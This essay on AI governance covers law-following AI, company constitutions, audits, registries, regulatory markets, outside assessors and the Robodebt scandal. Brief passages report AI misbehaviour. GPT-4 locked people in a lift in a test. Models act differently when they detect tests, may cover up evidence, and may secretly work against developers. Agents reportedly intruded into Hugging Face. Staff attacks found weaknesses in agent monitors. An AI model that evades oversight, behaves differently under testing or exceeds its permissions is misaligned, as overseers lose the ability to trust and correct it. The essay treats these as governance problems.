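The law also has practical advantages over ethics. People largely agree on where to find it, and courts can settle arguments about what it means. Kolt and colleagues add that legislatures and courts keep revising the law, so a system designed to follow current law would have an up-to-date standard that its maker didn't have to write. Centuries of disputes have also produced detailed rules for people in particular roles. Under agency law, for example, someone acting for another person must sometimes go back and ask what that person wants, and can delegate the job only within limits.

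Legal scholars used to assume that programmers would have to translate each law into computer code. Language models can now read statutes as written, search for recent cases and, in a hard case, consult a lawyer. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose giving agents a general motivation to obey the law instead of a fixed list of legal commands. They would start with the core of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules on compensating people for harm, rather than insist on every law, because it matters far more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking.

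Their case is strongest for government. Officials are often immune to lawsuits, so the threat of being sued is a weak safeguard. Human employees may refuse an unlawful order, but AI henchmen would carry it out.

At present the law imposes duties on people and organisations, not on software. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors" with duties but not necessarily rights. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies this as their central innovation. Kolt and colleagues point out that developers needn't wait for this change, because they can design a system to behave as if the rules for humans applied to it. Recent California and New York statutes already use a similar test, referring to the risk of an AI model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

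### Silence, injustice and rules written for people

The law leaves most choices open. Flattery is generally legal, so a law-abiding version of GPT-4o could have been just as sycophantic. Kolt and colleagues accept this and describe legal compliance as a lower bound for good behaviour. An agent that breaks the law fails whatever else it does well, but the law won't supply many of the terms that users care about.

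Some laws are also wrong. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system must clearly refuse to comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. This is surely right, but it brings back the problem in step 2, because somebody has to choose the moral standard that overrides the law. One option they discuss is international human rights law, which at least is public and wasn't written by an AI company. It would help less with a tax law that hurts a minority too weak to get it changed. If agents could choose which tax laws to follow, the law would no longer apply equally to everyone, but if they never resisted any law, they could never show that one should be repealed, as civil disobedience sometimes has.

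It may be unclear whose law applies. For example, a user in Berlin might ask an agent made in California and running on a server in Ireland to write about someone in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues list the locations of the user, the developer, the server and the people affected among the possible grounds for choosing a jurisdiction. An agent can look up these locations, but they don't determine which one should count. The legitimacy argument is also weaker here, since the person in Brazil had no vote in Germany, Ireland or California.

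Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, complain that courts answer questions about agents' conduct long after the event, if at all. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks by agents, including the intrusion into Hugging Face four months earlier, in July. Blycha and colleagues propose checking each of an agent's actions against the law in force at that moment. This might apply existing rules much faster than courts do, but it couldn't supply a rule that no legislature or court had made.

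Many laws also presuppose a human mind. Fraud usually requires that someone knew a statement was false. If an AI agent writes a false advertisement, it may be hard to decide whether it lied or made a mistake, or whether either word applies. Legislators write laws expecting people to break them occasionally, but a self-driving car built never to exceed the speed limit would not speed even with a dying passenger on board.

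When the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict what a court would decide than to rely on its own legal reasoning. Prediction ties the agent's behaviour to a human authority, whereas an agent relying on its own reasoning might act on a conclusion that no lawyer would accept. In making this prediction, the agent must not treat a bribe, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon as a reason to think that its conduct is legal. American federal judges already make constrained predictions of this kind when they must guess how a state's highest court would rule.

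However, some questions about government power will probably never reach a court, so there is no ruling to predict. When a court does rule, the problem is that one judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country at once, whereas people respond to a new judgment slowly and unevenly. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. This would reduce the influence of one judge's eccentric views, but a mistake by the panel would spread just as fast.

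### Company constitutions and specifications

In practice, AI companies fill many of the gaps with their own documents. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. According to Kolt and colleagues, some of its values conflicted, and it gave little guidance on how to resolve those conflicts. Anthropic left those principles out of its 2026 revision and tried to give better guidance on conflicts.

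The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked rules in a "chain of command" and required models to comply with applicable laws. A ranking settles conflicts between higher and lower rules, but it doesn't help when rules of the same rank conflict or when no rule applies. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. The most basic is faithfulness to what people intend. Within limits OpenAI sets, a model should serve what people value and treat their instructions as usually the clearest evidence of it. OpenAI's reason was that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

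Both companies write and amend their own texts, with public comments as one influence at most, and the model interprets those texts in each conversation. It also interprets them during training. Under the method Anthropic described for its 2023 constitution, a model picked one principle each time it criticised an answer or compared two answers. Each principle would come up many times, but the procedure didn't require the model to weigh one against another.

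Lawyers who disagree about a statute can often consult records of the debates that produced it, and a higher court can correct a judge who misreads it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) found no equivalent of either in the usual way of training a model on written principles. Calling these principles a "constitution" is also slightly misleading, because a national constitution limits the government that enforces it, whereas a company can rewrite its model's constitution whenever it likes.

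### Evidence of how much discretion remains

In an early example of what can go wrong, He and colleagues told GPT-4 it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. Earlier passengers had mentioned a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors. When a couple who didn't seem to know about the virus asked for the lobby, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later released them on the grounds that keeping them there had begun to do more harm than good.

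To measure the problem, the researchers rewrote 56 principles from Claude's 2023 constitution as rules. Five openly available language models then judged whether the answers in a sample of real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The figure was above 85% for two rules, including one that required an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit."

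These figures make the disagreement look greater than it was, because a conversation counted as a disagreement even if only one of the five models differed from the rest. If each model departed from the common answer 13% of the time, independently of the others, all five would agree on only about half of the conversations. But a company that uses one of these models as the judge when training a chatbot gets only that model's readings.

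The researchers gave the models twelve instructions based on how courts read statutes, such as keeping strictly to a rule's words or following its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the models usually agreed more when they all had the same instruction than when they had none.

The researchers also used a language model to reword five rules so that different methods of reading them would give the same result. They scored disagreement from 0, when all the readings agreed, to 1, when they split evenly.

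| Original rule | Score | Revised rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty | 0.265 | Must not "promote or condone" them | 0.027 |
| Must "respect" everyone's privacy, property and other listed rights | 0.345 | Must not "infringe upon" them | 0.096 |

Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet a neutral account of medieval torture arguably satisfies the revised rule but breaks the original, because the account doesn't oppose torture. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent readings may not match what the rule's author intended. A court has reason to care about this difference because it would be replacing a rule that someone else had the authority to make.

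Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, looked for discretion in the human judgements that developers use for training. They took two public datasets of paired answers in which people had marked the answer they preferred. They also took 21 principles that Huang and colleagues had written to start the voting on their public constitution, and had GPT-4o judge which answer, if either, each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, so someone had to decide which principle mattered more.

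In other pairs, at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it. Buyl and colleagues call this a consensus, and they counted how often people or models chose the other answer anyway:

| Who chose | Anthropic's collection | Peking University's collection |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3 reward model trained on their choices | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3 chatbot before training with that reward model | 66.1% | 48.2% |
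| The same chatbot afterwards | 67.3% | 50.3% |

The reward model came fairly close to the human pattern, but training the chatbot with it made almost no difference. Some of that gap may come from the test, in which the chatbot chose between two answers instead of writing its own.

Buyl and colleagues call choices against a consensus arbitrary, which is too strong. The people who made those choices weren't working from these 21 principles, and a consensus could be a single principle with the other twenty neutral. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what the principles favoured. When it made its own choices, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but those choices were being compared with its own judgements of the principles. The finding that principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs is more useful, though it also depends on GPT-4o's judgements. It suggests that even a sensible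 list of principles leaves many decisions to whoever applies it. Judges have discretion too, but they usually have to give reasons, and their decisions affect later cases gradually. Annotators give no reasons, and a model can repeat the pattern it learns from their choices in millions of conversations.

### An anonymous critic and two readings of "respect privacy"

Suppose a restaurant owner asks a chatbot to find out who runs an anonymous account that keeps accusing her kitchen of causing food poisoning. The chatbot can search the web, and its instructions include "respect privacy." Kolt and colleagues use a similar request to show how a rule can be ambiguous.

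On a narrow reading, privacy covers only what people keep private. The critic has publicly mentioned a street, a job and a dog, so the chatbot may use these facts to work out the critic's name. A broad reading starts from the rule's purpose, which is to let people control what others know about them. The critic chose to be anonymous, and combining the scattered facts would defeat that choice, so the chatbot should refuse.

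Lawyers would consider both readings reasonable. Changing "respect" to "not infringe upon" wouldn't settle which one applies, because the chatbot would still have to decide whether combining public facts infringes anyone's privacy. A duty to obey the law might not settle it either, because some places may have no law against the owner piecing the facts together, while European data protection law can cover information that people have published themselves.

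American courts have a procedure for a closely related dispute, in which a business asks a judge to make a website reveal its critics' names. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court held that the business must first try to notify the critics, so that they can object. The business must also identify the exact statements it complains about and produce evidence for its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the critics' right to speak anonymously.

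The chatbot can describe both sides, perhaps better than most lawyers, but it has only the owner's account. It can't notify the critic or order anyone to hand over the medical and kitchen inspection records that might show who is telling the truth. Its maker can rewrite the rule but can't bind the critic to it, since the critic may never have used the chatbot. A judge can order the website to comply, and a higher court can review that decision if the critic appeals.

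The chatbot should therefore probably refuse and tell the owner that she can go to court. If the refusal is wrong, she can still get the name from a judge, whereas the critic can't become anonymous again once the chatbot has revealed it. The broad reading is safer here for that reason, even if the narrow reading is just as faithful to the words.

Going to court would cost the owner money and probably take months, and no court could hear every request of this kind that chatbots receive. Courts deal with similar numbers of human disputes by deciding a few cases and publishing reasons that settle many others. They could do the same for chatbots only if someone brought the first cases, and a critic whose name a chatbot revealed in a private conversation may never find out how the owner got it.

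## Auditing, enforcement and appeal

People who never learn that an algorithm harmed them can't sue. An agreement on what algorithms may do therefore needs inspectors who look for violations without waiting for a complaint, and someone with the power to act on what they find. Software that screens job applications is a useful test case, because a rejected applicant usually sees only the rejection.

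### Testing what a system does

Rahwan wanted professional auditors to judge algorithms by their behaviour, since source code reveals little about how an algorithm will treat people. For example, an auditor would submit the same application under two names to check whether an irrelevant fact, such as a name, changed the outcome. For a self-driving car, the auditor would simulate traffic and check whether the car protected its passengers at the expense of cyclists.

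One round of testing can miss a rare fault. Suppose the screening software wrongly rejects one applicant in 5,000 because it misreads an unusual qualification. A test with 1,000 typical applications has an 18% chance of triggering the fault at least once. If a million people apply in a year, about 200 will lose a chance at a job.

Software may also behave better during a test than afterwards. Rahwan's example is the "defeat device", which lets a car pass an official emissions test and then weakens the emissions controls on the road. A self-driving car might detect a simulation because it contained far more ethical dilemmas than real traffic does. Rahwan therefore wanted auditors to keep checking systems in everyday use. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI have since found that language models may behave differently when they detect a test, according to UA.News' *OpenAI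 to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

People can't watch every decision an algorithm makes, so Rahwan suggested giving part of the work to what Amitai and Oren Etzioni call "oversight programs". Such a program could measure the bias of a news feed in real time and raise an alarm if it passed a set threshold. Somebody would still have to choose the threshold and protect the program from the system it watches. According to its *Updates*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

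Testing behaviour from outside is not enough either. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, considers how to test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. An outsider can send it prompts and read the answers, but can't find out how often real users send such prompts, which filters shaped the answers, or whether the company later changed the model. Rahwan is right that auditors learn little from code, but they need other records from inside the company to interpret their tests.

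### Registers of models and agents

Governments mostly lack those records too, and know little beyond what AI companies choose to disclose. In July 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for the most advanced models, starting just above the size of GPT-4. Before deploying such a model in the country, its developer would have to tell the government:

- how much computing power and data it used in training, and how large the model is;
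- what the training data was and where it came from;
- what tests it ran;
- what it knows about the model's abilities and risks.

The developer would not have to meet any safety standard, and the government would keep the information confidential. Hadfield wants officials to learn enough to decide later what rules are needed.

Enforcement would fall partly on customers. A business that bought an unregistered model would face penalties, just as an employer can for not checking that a new recruit may legally work in the country. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the model's registration, and customers would have to stop using the model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch".

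The registry would close only part of the gap. A developer that used a model only internally might not have to register it, yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI's internal tests. Confidential disclosure also would not directly help a rejected job applicant. A government that can suspend a model without first setting a standard has a great deal of discretion, so the developer and its customers would need a way to challenge a suspension.

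Hadfield's second register would cover AI agents that act in the economy. She borrows a test from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things online. Such an agent might hire people, sign contracts with suppliers and set prices. A supplier it failed to pay would need to know whom to sue. Companies already register an address where people can serve legal papers, and Hadfield would require something similar for agents. The register could link each agent to a responsible person or business, or list the agent's own assets if the law let people sue it directly. The state could cancel the registration of an agent that broke the law.

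A register needs a definition of what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* points out that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent may already be a group of copies running on several models. If the online seller made forty copies of itself for an afternoon and one of them defrauded a customer, a register of individual agents might be out of date before anyone complained. Linking all forty to the business that launched them looks more practical. According to AI Frontiers' *We need better infrastructure*, a workshop that Hadfield co-hosted in August 2026 informed new proposals for registering agents so that people can trace harms to a responsible party.

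### How a regulatory market would work

Registration identifies who is responsible but doesn't say what they must do. Hadfield doubts that officials can write detailed technical rules for systems they understand less well than the companies do. Many governments have left the details to industry, which means that private firms decide how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the goals and private regulators compete to find ways of meeting them. (Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such a market would regulate.)

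For the screening software, it would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, the software must not produce differences between groups that would break American employment discrimination law.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve that outcome.
3. The law requires the software's maker to sign up with one of them. The maker chooses which and pays the fee.
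4. The private regulator turns the outcome into specific requirements, such as monthly tests on real applications, and checks that the maker meets them.
5. A maker in good standing with its regulator is in good standing with the government. A maker without a regulator faces penalties.
6. The government checks the results. If a regulator's customers keep missing the outcome, it suspends or cancels the regulator's licence.

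The first step gives voters some influence over the choice of values. As Hadfield notes, there are many incompatible measures of algorithmic bias, and a government could pick one. In the COMPAS dispute no public body made that choice. Competition comes afterwards, over how to meet the standard at the lowest cost. Hadfield expects the fees to attract investment in testing methods that don't yet exist.

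American stockbrokers already answer to a private regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules. But FINRA has no competitors, so the government could hardly close it without leaving brokers unregulated. Hadfield argues that with several licensed regulators, the government could credibly threaten to close one.

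One objection to private regulators is that companies will choose the most lenient one. Hadfield accepts that these regulators will want to please their customers, and thinks this is useful when it leads to cheaper ways of achieving the same result. The threat of losing their whole business if they are caught missing the government's targets should stop them from becoming too lenient. As with the fines for colluding firms, this threat works only if the chance of the penalty multiplied by its cost is at least the extra profit from misbehaving.

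Suppose leniency would earn a regulator an extra $3 million a year, and its licence is worth $60 million. The threat of losing the licence deters leniency if the yearly chance of losing it is at least 5%. For hiring software that seems achievable, because thousands of decisions soon show whether the software treats groups differently. Reaching 5% is much harder for another of Hadfield's examples, the requirement that a model not make it easier to build a biological weapon. If a failure would come to light only once in fifty years, the yearly chance is 2% and the expected loss is $1.2 million a year, so leniency is still profitable. Spot checks by the government would raise the chance of losing the licence, and so might rivals who report a regulator that misrepresents risks. But rivals could also find it more profitable to relax their own tests.

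The other objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Hadfield replies that government officials are vulnerable to capture too, through campaign donations, the hope of a job in the industry, and a shortage of expertise. She thinks private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured, and may be less so, because their fees can pay for experts. Fees may help with expertise, but a company that pays a regulator's fees has more direct influence over it than over a civil servant. Private regulators could also capture the officials who license them by lobbying. Hadfield concedes that the model's integrity depends entirely on how well the government can regulate the private regulators.

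### American laws on independent verification

In 2026 several American states passed weaker versions of this idea. Their bills usually call the private checkers "independent verification organisations". According to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for such laws, Virginia was first, in April, but it only ordered a study of how to set these organisations up. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill closer to Hadfield's design. The state would set safety outcomes and authorise competing organisations to check whether companies meet them, but Fathom notes that verification would be voluntary.

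California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September, is also voluntary. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. A state agency has until 2028 to write the criteria for designating organisations and the procedures for removing them. A designated organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law gives the organisation no right of access, so it can see only what the company agrees to show it. The organisation must describe its methods and any changes in its funding in an annual report to the state, but it doesn't have to report how any particular system performed.

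A developer might still volunteer, because courts can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm. The agency must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It only has to consult consumer and labour groups "as appropriate", so job applicants have a weaker role in revising the standards than the people who build the software. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

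Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July, as the first state law to require outside audits of large developers of frontier models. Another firm, Cooley (2026), sees a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their procedures work.

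Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill in June. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a federal centre would license the verifiers, who would report violations to the US attorney general and to the attorneys general of states that opted in. Those officials could then ask a court for penalties or an order to stop the violation. The draft would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats quickly opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

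The revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says that the bill's requirements, including independent audits, would vary with the size of the developer. The bill would license competing verifiers and let the government cancel their licences if their work proved unreliable. Fathom supports the bill but wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill's standard concerns catastrophic risk, so even a strong version wouldn't help someone treated unfairly by hiring software.

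### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have let in assessors they chose themselves. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require it to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other assessors have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

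Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with an NGO to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the access but not the authority, because a bank examiner works for the state, and the bank can't choose another examiner or end the supervision.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.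 Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't pre-approved. The limit on conversations matters because employees can tell an assessor where to look. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The companies also have a real security concern. METR disclosed in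 August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they hadn't reached anything sensitive.

METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and of the automated research section on 5 November. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns Anthropic's February report, lists the private evidence METR used. METR saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark the conclusions that drew on private evidence, but readers can't check that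 evidence.

Hands-on tests can find specific faults. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. An outsider who could only send prompts to a public chatbot could not have tested these internal systems.

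METR can pressure Anthropic only through publicity. It can object publicly when the company removes something from a report, but it can't make the company release the evidence or change a model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. It proposes a clearing house to accredit and fund assessors independently. That would make assessors less dependent on the companies, but it would not make testing easier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

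### Complaints from the people affected

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, separates auditing from appeals. The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. Users who object to a decision about a post or an account can complain to the platform and also take the dispute to an outside settlement body that a national regulator has certified. Using the outside body is free or nearly free for the user, and the platform usually pays the fee. The table compares these bodies with the American ones and with Hadfield's proposed regulators.

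| Body | Who chooses it | What it may see | What it can compel | Can an affected person appeal to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Most internal systems | Nothing | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Agreed models, data and employees | Nothing | No |
| California verification organisation | The developer, from a state list | Whatever the developer agrees to | Nothing | No |
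| Private regulator in Hadfield's market | The developer, from a licensed list | Whatever its licence and rules require | Compliance with its rules | Not in her outline |
| EU platform auditor | The platform | All relevant data and premises | A written response to its recommendations | No |
| EU dispute settlement body | The user, from a certified list | What the two sides submit | Nothing binding | Yes |

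Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can take complaints to an out-of-court dispute body, which sees only one case at a time. The bodies with the most information about a platform don't hear complaints. A user can contest the removal of a post, or a decision to make it less visible, but can't use this process to challenge a ranking formula like the one Facebook adopted in 2018. The platform must take part in good faith but may reject the result, and the user can then go to court. Separately, the European Commission can fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

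Binding orders still come from public authorities, usually after harm has occurred. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state didn't need OpenAI's permission to sue, and a court can order the company to produce documents that an invited assessor might never see. A rejected job applicant can also sue, but first has to suspect that the software was at fault. European data protection law helps a little by entitling people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions.

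Hadfield's market could include appeals without much redesign. The government could license private regulators on the condition that they hear complaints from people affected by their customers' systems and publish how many they uphold. The rejected applicant could then appeal to a regulator with the power to order the software's maker to reconsider. The government would also get evidence it needs to identify lenient regulators and cancel their licences. Job applicants who didn't know that software screened their applications would still not complain, so employers would have to tell them about the software and where to appeal.

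## When the institutions themselves fail

An appeal helps only the person who makes it, unless somebody applies the ruling to everyone else. Rahwan's social contract and the implied terms of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield both rely on institutions to do this. Australia's institutions didn't do it for Robodebt, an automated calculation the government used between 2015 and 2019 to claim debts from people who had received welfare benefits. A statute defined which income counted, a tribunal heard appeals and an ombudsman investigated, yet the scheme ran for more than four years.

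### A year's pay divided by 26

In Australia, a person's benefit depends on what they earn each fortnight, so recipients had to report their income every fortnight. Murphy (2021) explains this in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a judgment approving the first settlement of a class action over the scheme. Employers separately reported pay to the tax office, sometimes as one figure for the whole year. Officials had compared the two records for years, but they treated a mismatch only as a reason to open a file. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer.

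Robodebt replaced most of that work with arithmetic. A royal commission later investigated the scheme, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview, which describes these steps:

1. The Department of Human Services compared the pay an employer had reported with the income the person had reported, and told the person to explain any difference online.
2. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the department divided that figure equally among the fortnights it covered.
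3. It recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned that amount in every fortnight.
4. It demanded the difference, and could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose a student has no work for the first half of the year, claims a benefit and correctly reports no income. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $26,000 in the second half. Her employer reports the pay for the full year. For simplicity, say the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100.

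| | In reality | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in each of the first 13 fortnights | $0 | $1,000 |
| Pay in each of the last 13 fortnights | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due in each of the first 13 fortnights | $500 | $50 |
| Total overpayment | $0 | $5,850 |

With the penalty, she would owe $6,435 for benefits she was entitled to. She could clear her name by proving when she had worked, but the letter might arrive five years later, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department also left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

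The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

### Rulings for one person at a time

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to the cabinet a few weeks later didn't mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed.

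People who challenged their debts usually had a good chance of winning. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 others in which it accepted averaging in the circumstances. In March 2017 one tribunal member, Professor Carney, asked the department to address specific questions of law. The department declined to attend the hearing and sent written arguments that didn't consider whether averaging was lawful, and Carney ruled that it was unlawful.

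The department did what the tribunal ordered in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this first level, so other recipients couldn't cite them. The department never appealed to the higher level, which usually did publish its decisions. In one case, the internal recommendation in May 2018 was not to appeal because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena."

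The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in early 2017. Social Services supplied a new legal opinion that allowed averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and falsely said that the scheme had since changed. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited that report against their critics for years.

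The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues while they were preparing the cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because criminal courts can't use key admissions from its investigation.

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. Victoria Legal Aid argued in court submissions that the government was claiming debts on the basis of "predictions and speculation" about what people had earned. In the first case, Masterton, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings without a ruling. But it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who concluded in September that averaged pay couldn't prove a debt without evidence of a steady income. On 19 November the government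 announced it would stop relying on averaging alone. Eight days later it agreed to a court declaration that the debt in the second case, Amato, was invalid.

Even then, the courts had incomplete information. When Murphy approved a $112 million settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission then made thousands of documents public, and lawyers used them to negotiate up to $548.5 million more. Beach wrote in approving the new settlement that the lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017. Neither judge held a trial on what officials knew.

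### A statute with the answer in it

Incomplete contracts cause trouble when they don't specify what to do, but the Australian statute specified that entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income. A related act required the head of Social Services to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. The lawyers in 2014 and most of the tribunal's decisions on the point were also right about the law. But their conclusions stayed in private files, and according to Kyrou nobody told the head of the department about the adverse decisions.

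Enforcement failed more badly. The tribunal could cancel one person's debt but could not stop the government from using the same calculation on others. Ministers could have stopped it, but they wanted the savings. No case reached the Federal Court until 2019.

The government also avoided the proper route for revising the law, which was to ask parliament to permit averaging. That would have meant changing people's past entitlements years later, and the royal commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition. Officials left averaging out of the proposal and so got the new rule without anyone having to defend it.

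Some of these faults have remedies. Kyrou describes a bill for a replacement tribunal that must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions, can compel a department to attend, and has a senior panel whose rulings other members must consider. He would like to think that such a tribunal would have taken up the scheme by March 2017. He accepts that the department could have avoided a ruling by the panel, and its conduct in Masterton suggests how it might have done so.

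The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended making the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit such systems. Both would be useful, but ignorance wasn't the main problem. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister explaining how averaging produced wrong debts, yet the scheme continued for almost three more years.

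### Full-stack alignment and its remedy

Robodebt served its operator and still did harm, which is the kind of failure that Edelman and colleagues want to prevent. Their answer is "full-stack alignment", which means aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. They give three reasons why this is hard:

- Incentives at one level, such as a company's need for revenue, distort values at another.
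- People struggle to express collective goals. If politicians judge schools by test scores, voters argue about how to raise scores, and nobody puts forward the goal of educating creative citizens.
- Renegotiation is slow. Elections and regulation take years or decades to correct a problem, while technology changes much faster.

Much of this fits Robodebt. The benefit was meant to support people in the fortnights when they earned little. The budget replaced that purpose with a forecast that a package of measures, mainly Robodebt, would save $1.7 billion over five years.

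Edelman and colleagues blame part of the problem on how institutions and AI systems record values. A list of preferences shows that someone chose one thing over another but not why, so a person who scrolls out of compulsion looks the same as one who enjoys it. Written principles leave a model to work out what the words mean. A moderation system with a rule against slurs, for example, may ban members of a minority who use a slur they have reclaimed.

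They propose "thick" models of value instead. These would distinguish a value from a craving or a passing fad, and record a person's reasons for holding it and its connections to other values and to shared norms. An assistant might then learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. The reasons should also help a system apply values in new situations. For example, the fact that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible is more useful than a record of the times they told the truth.

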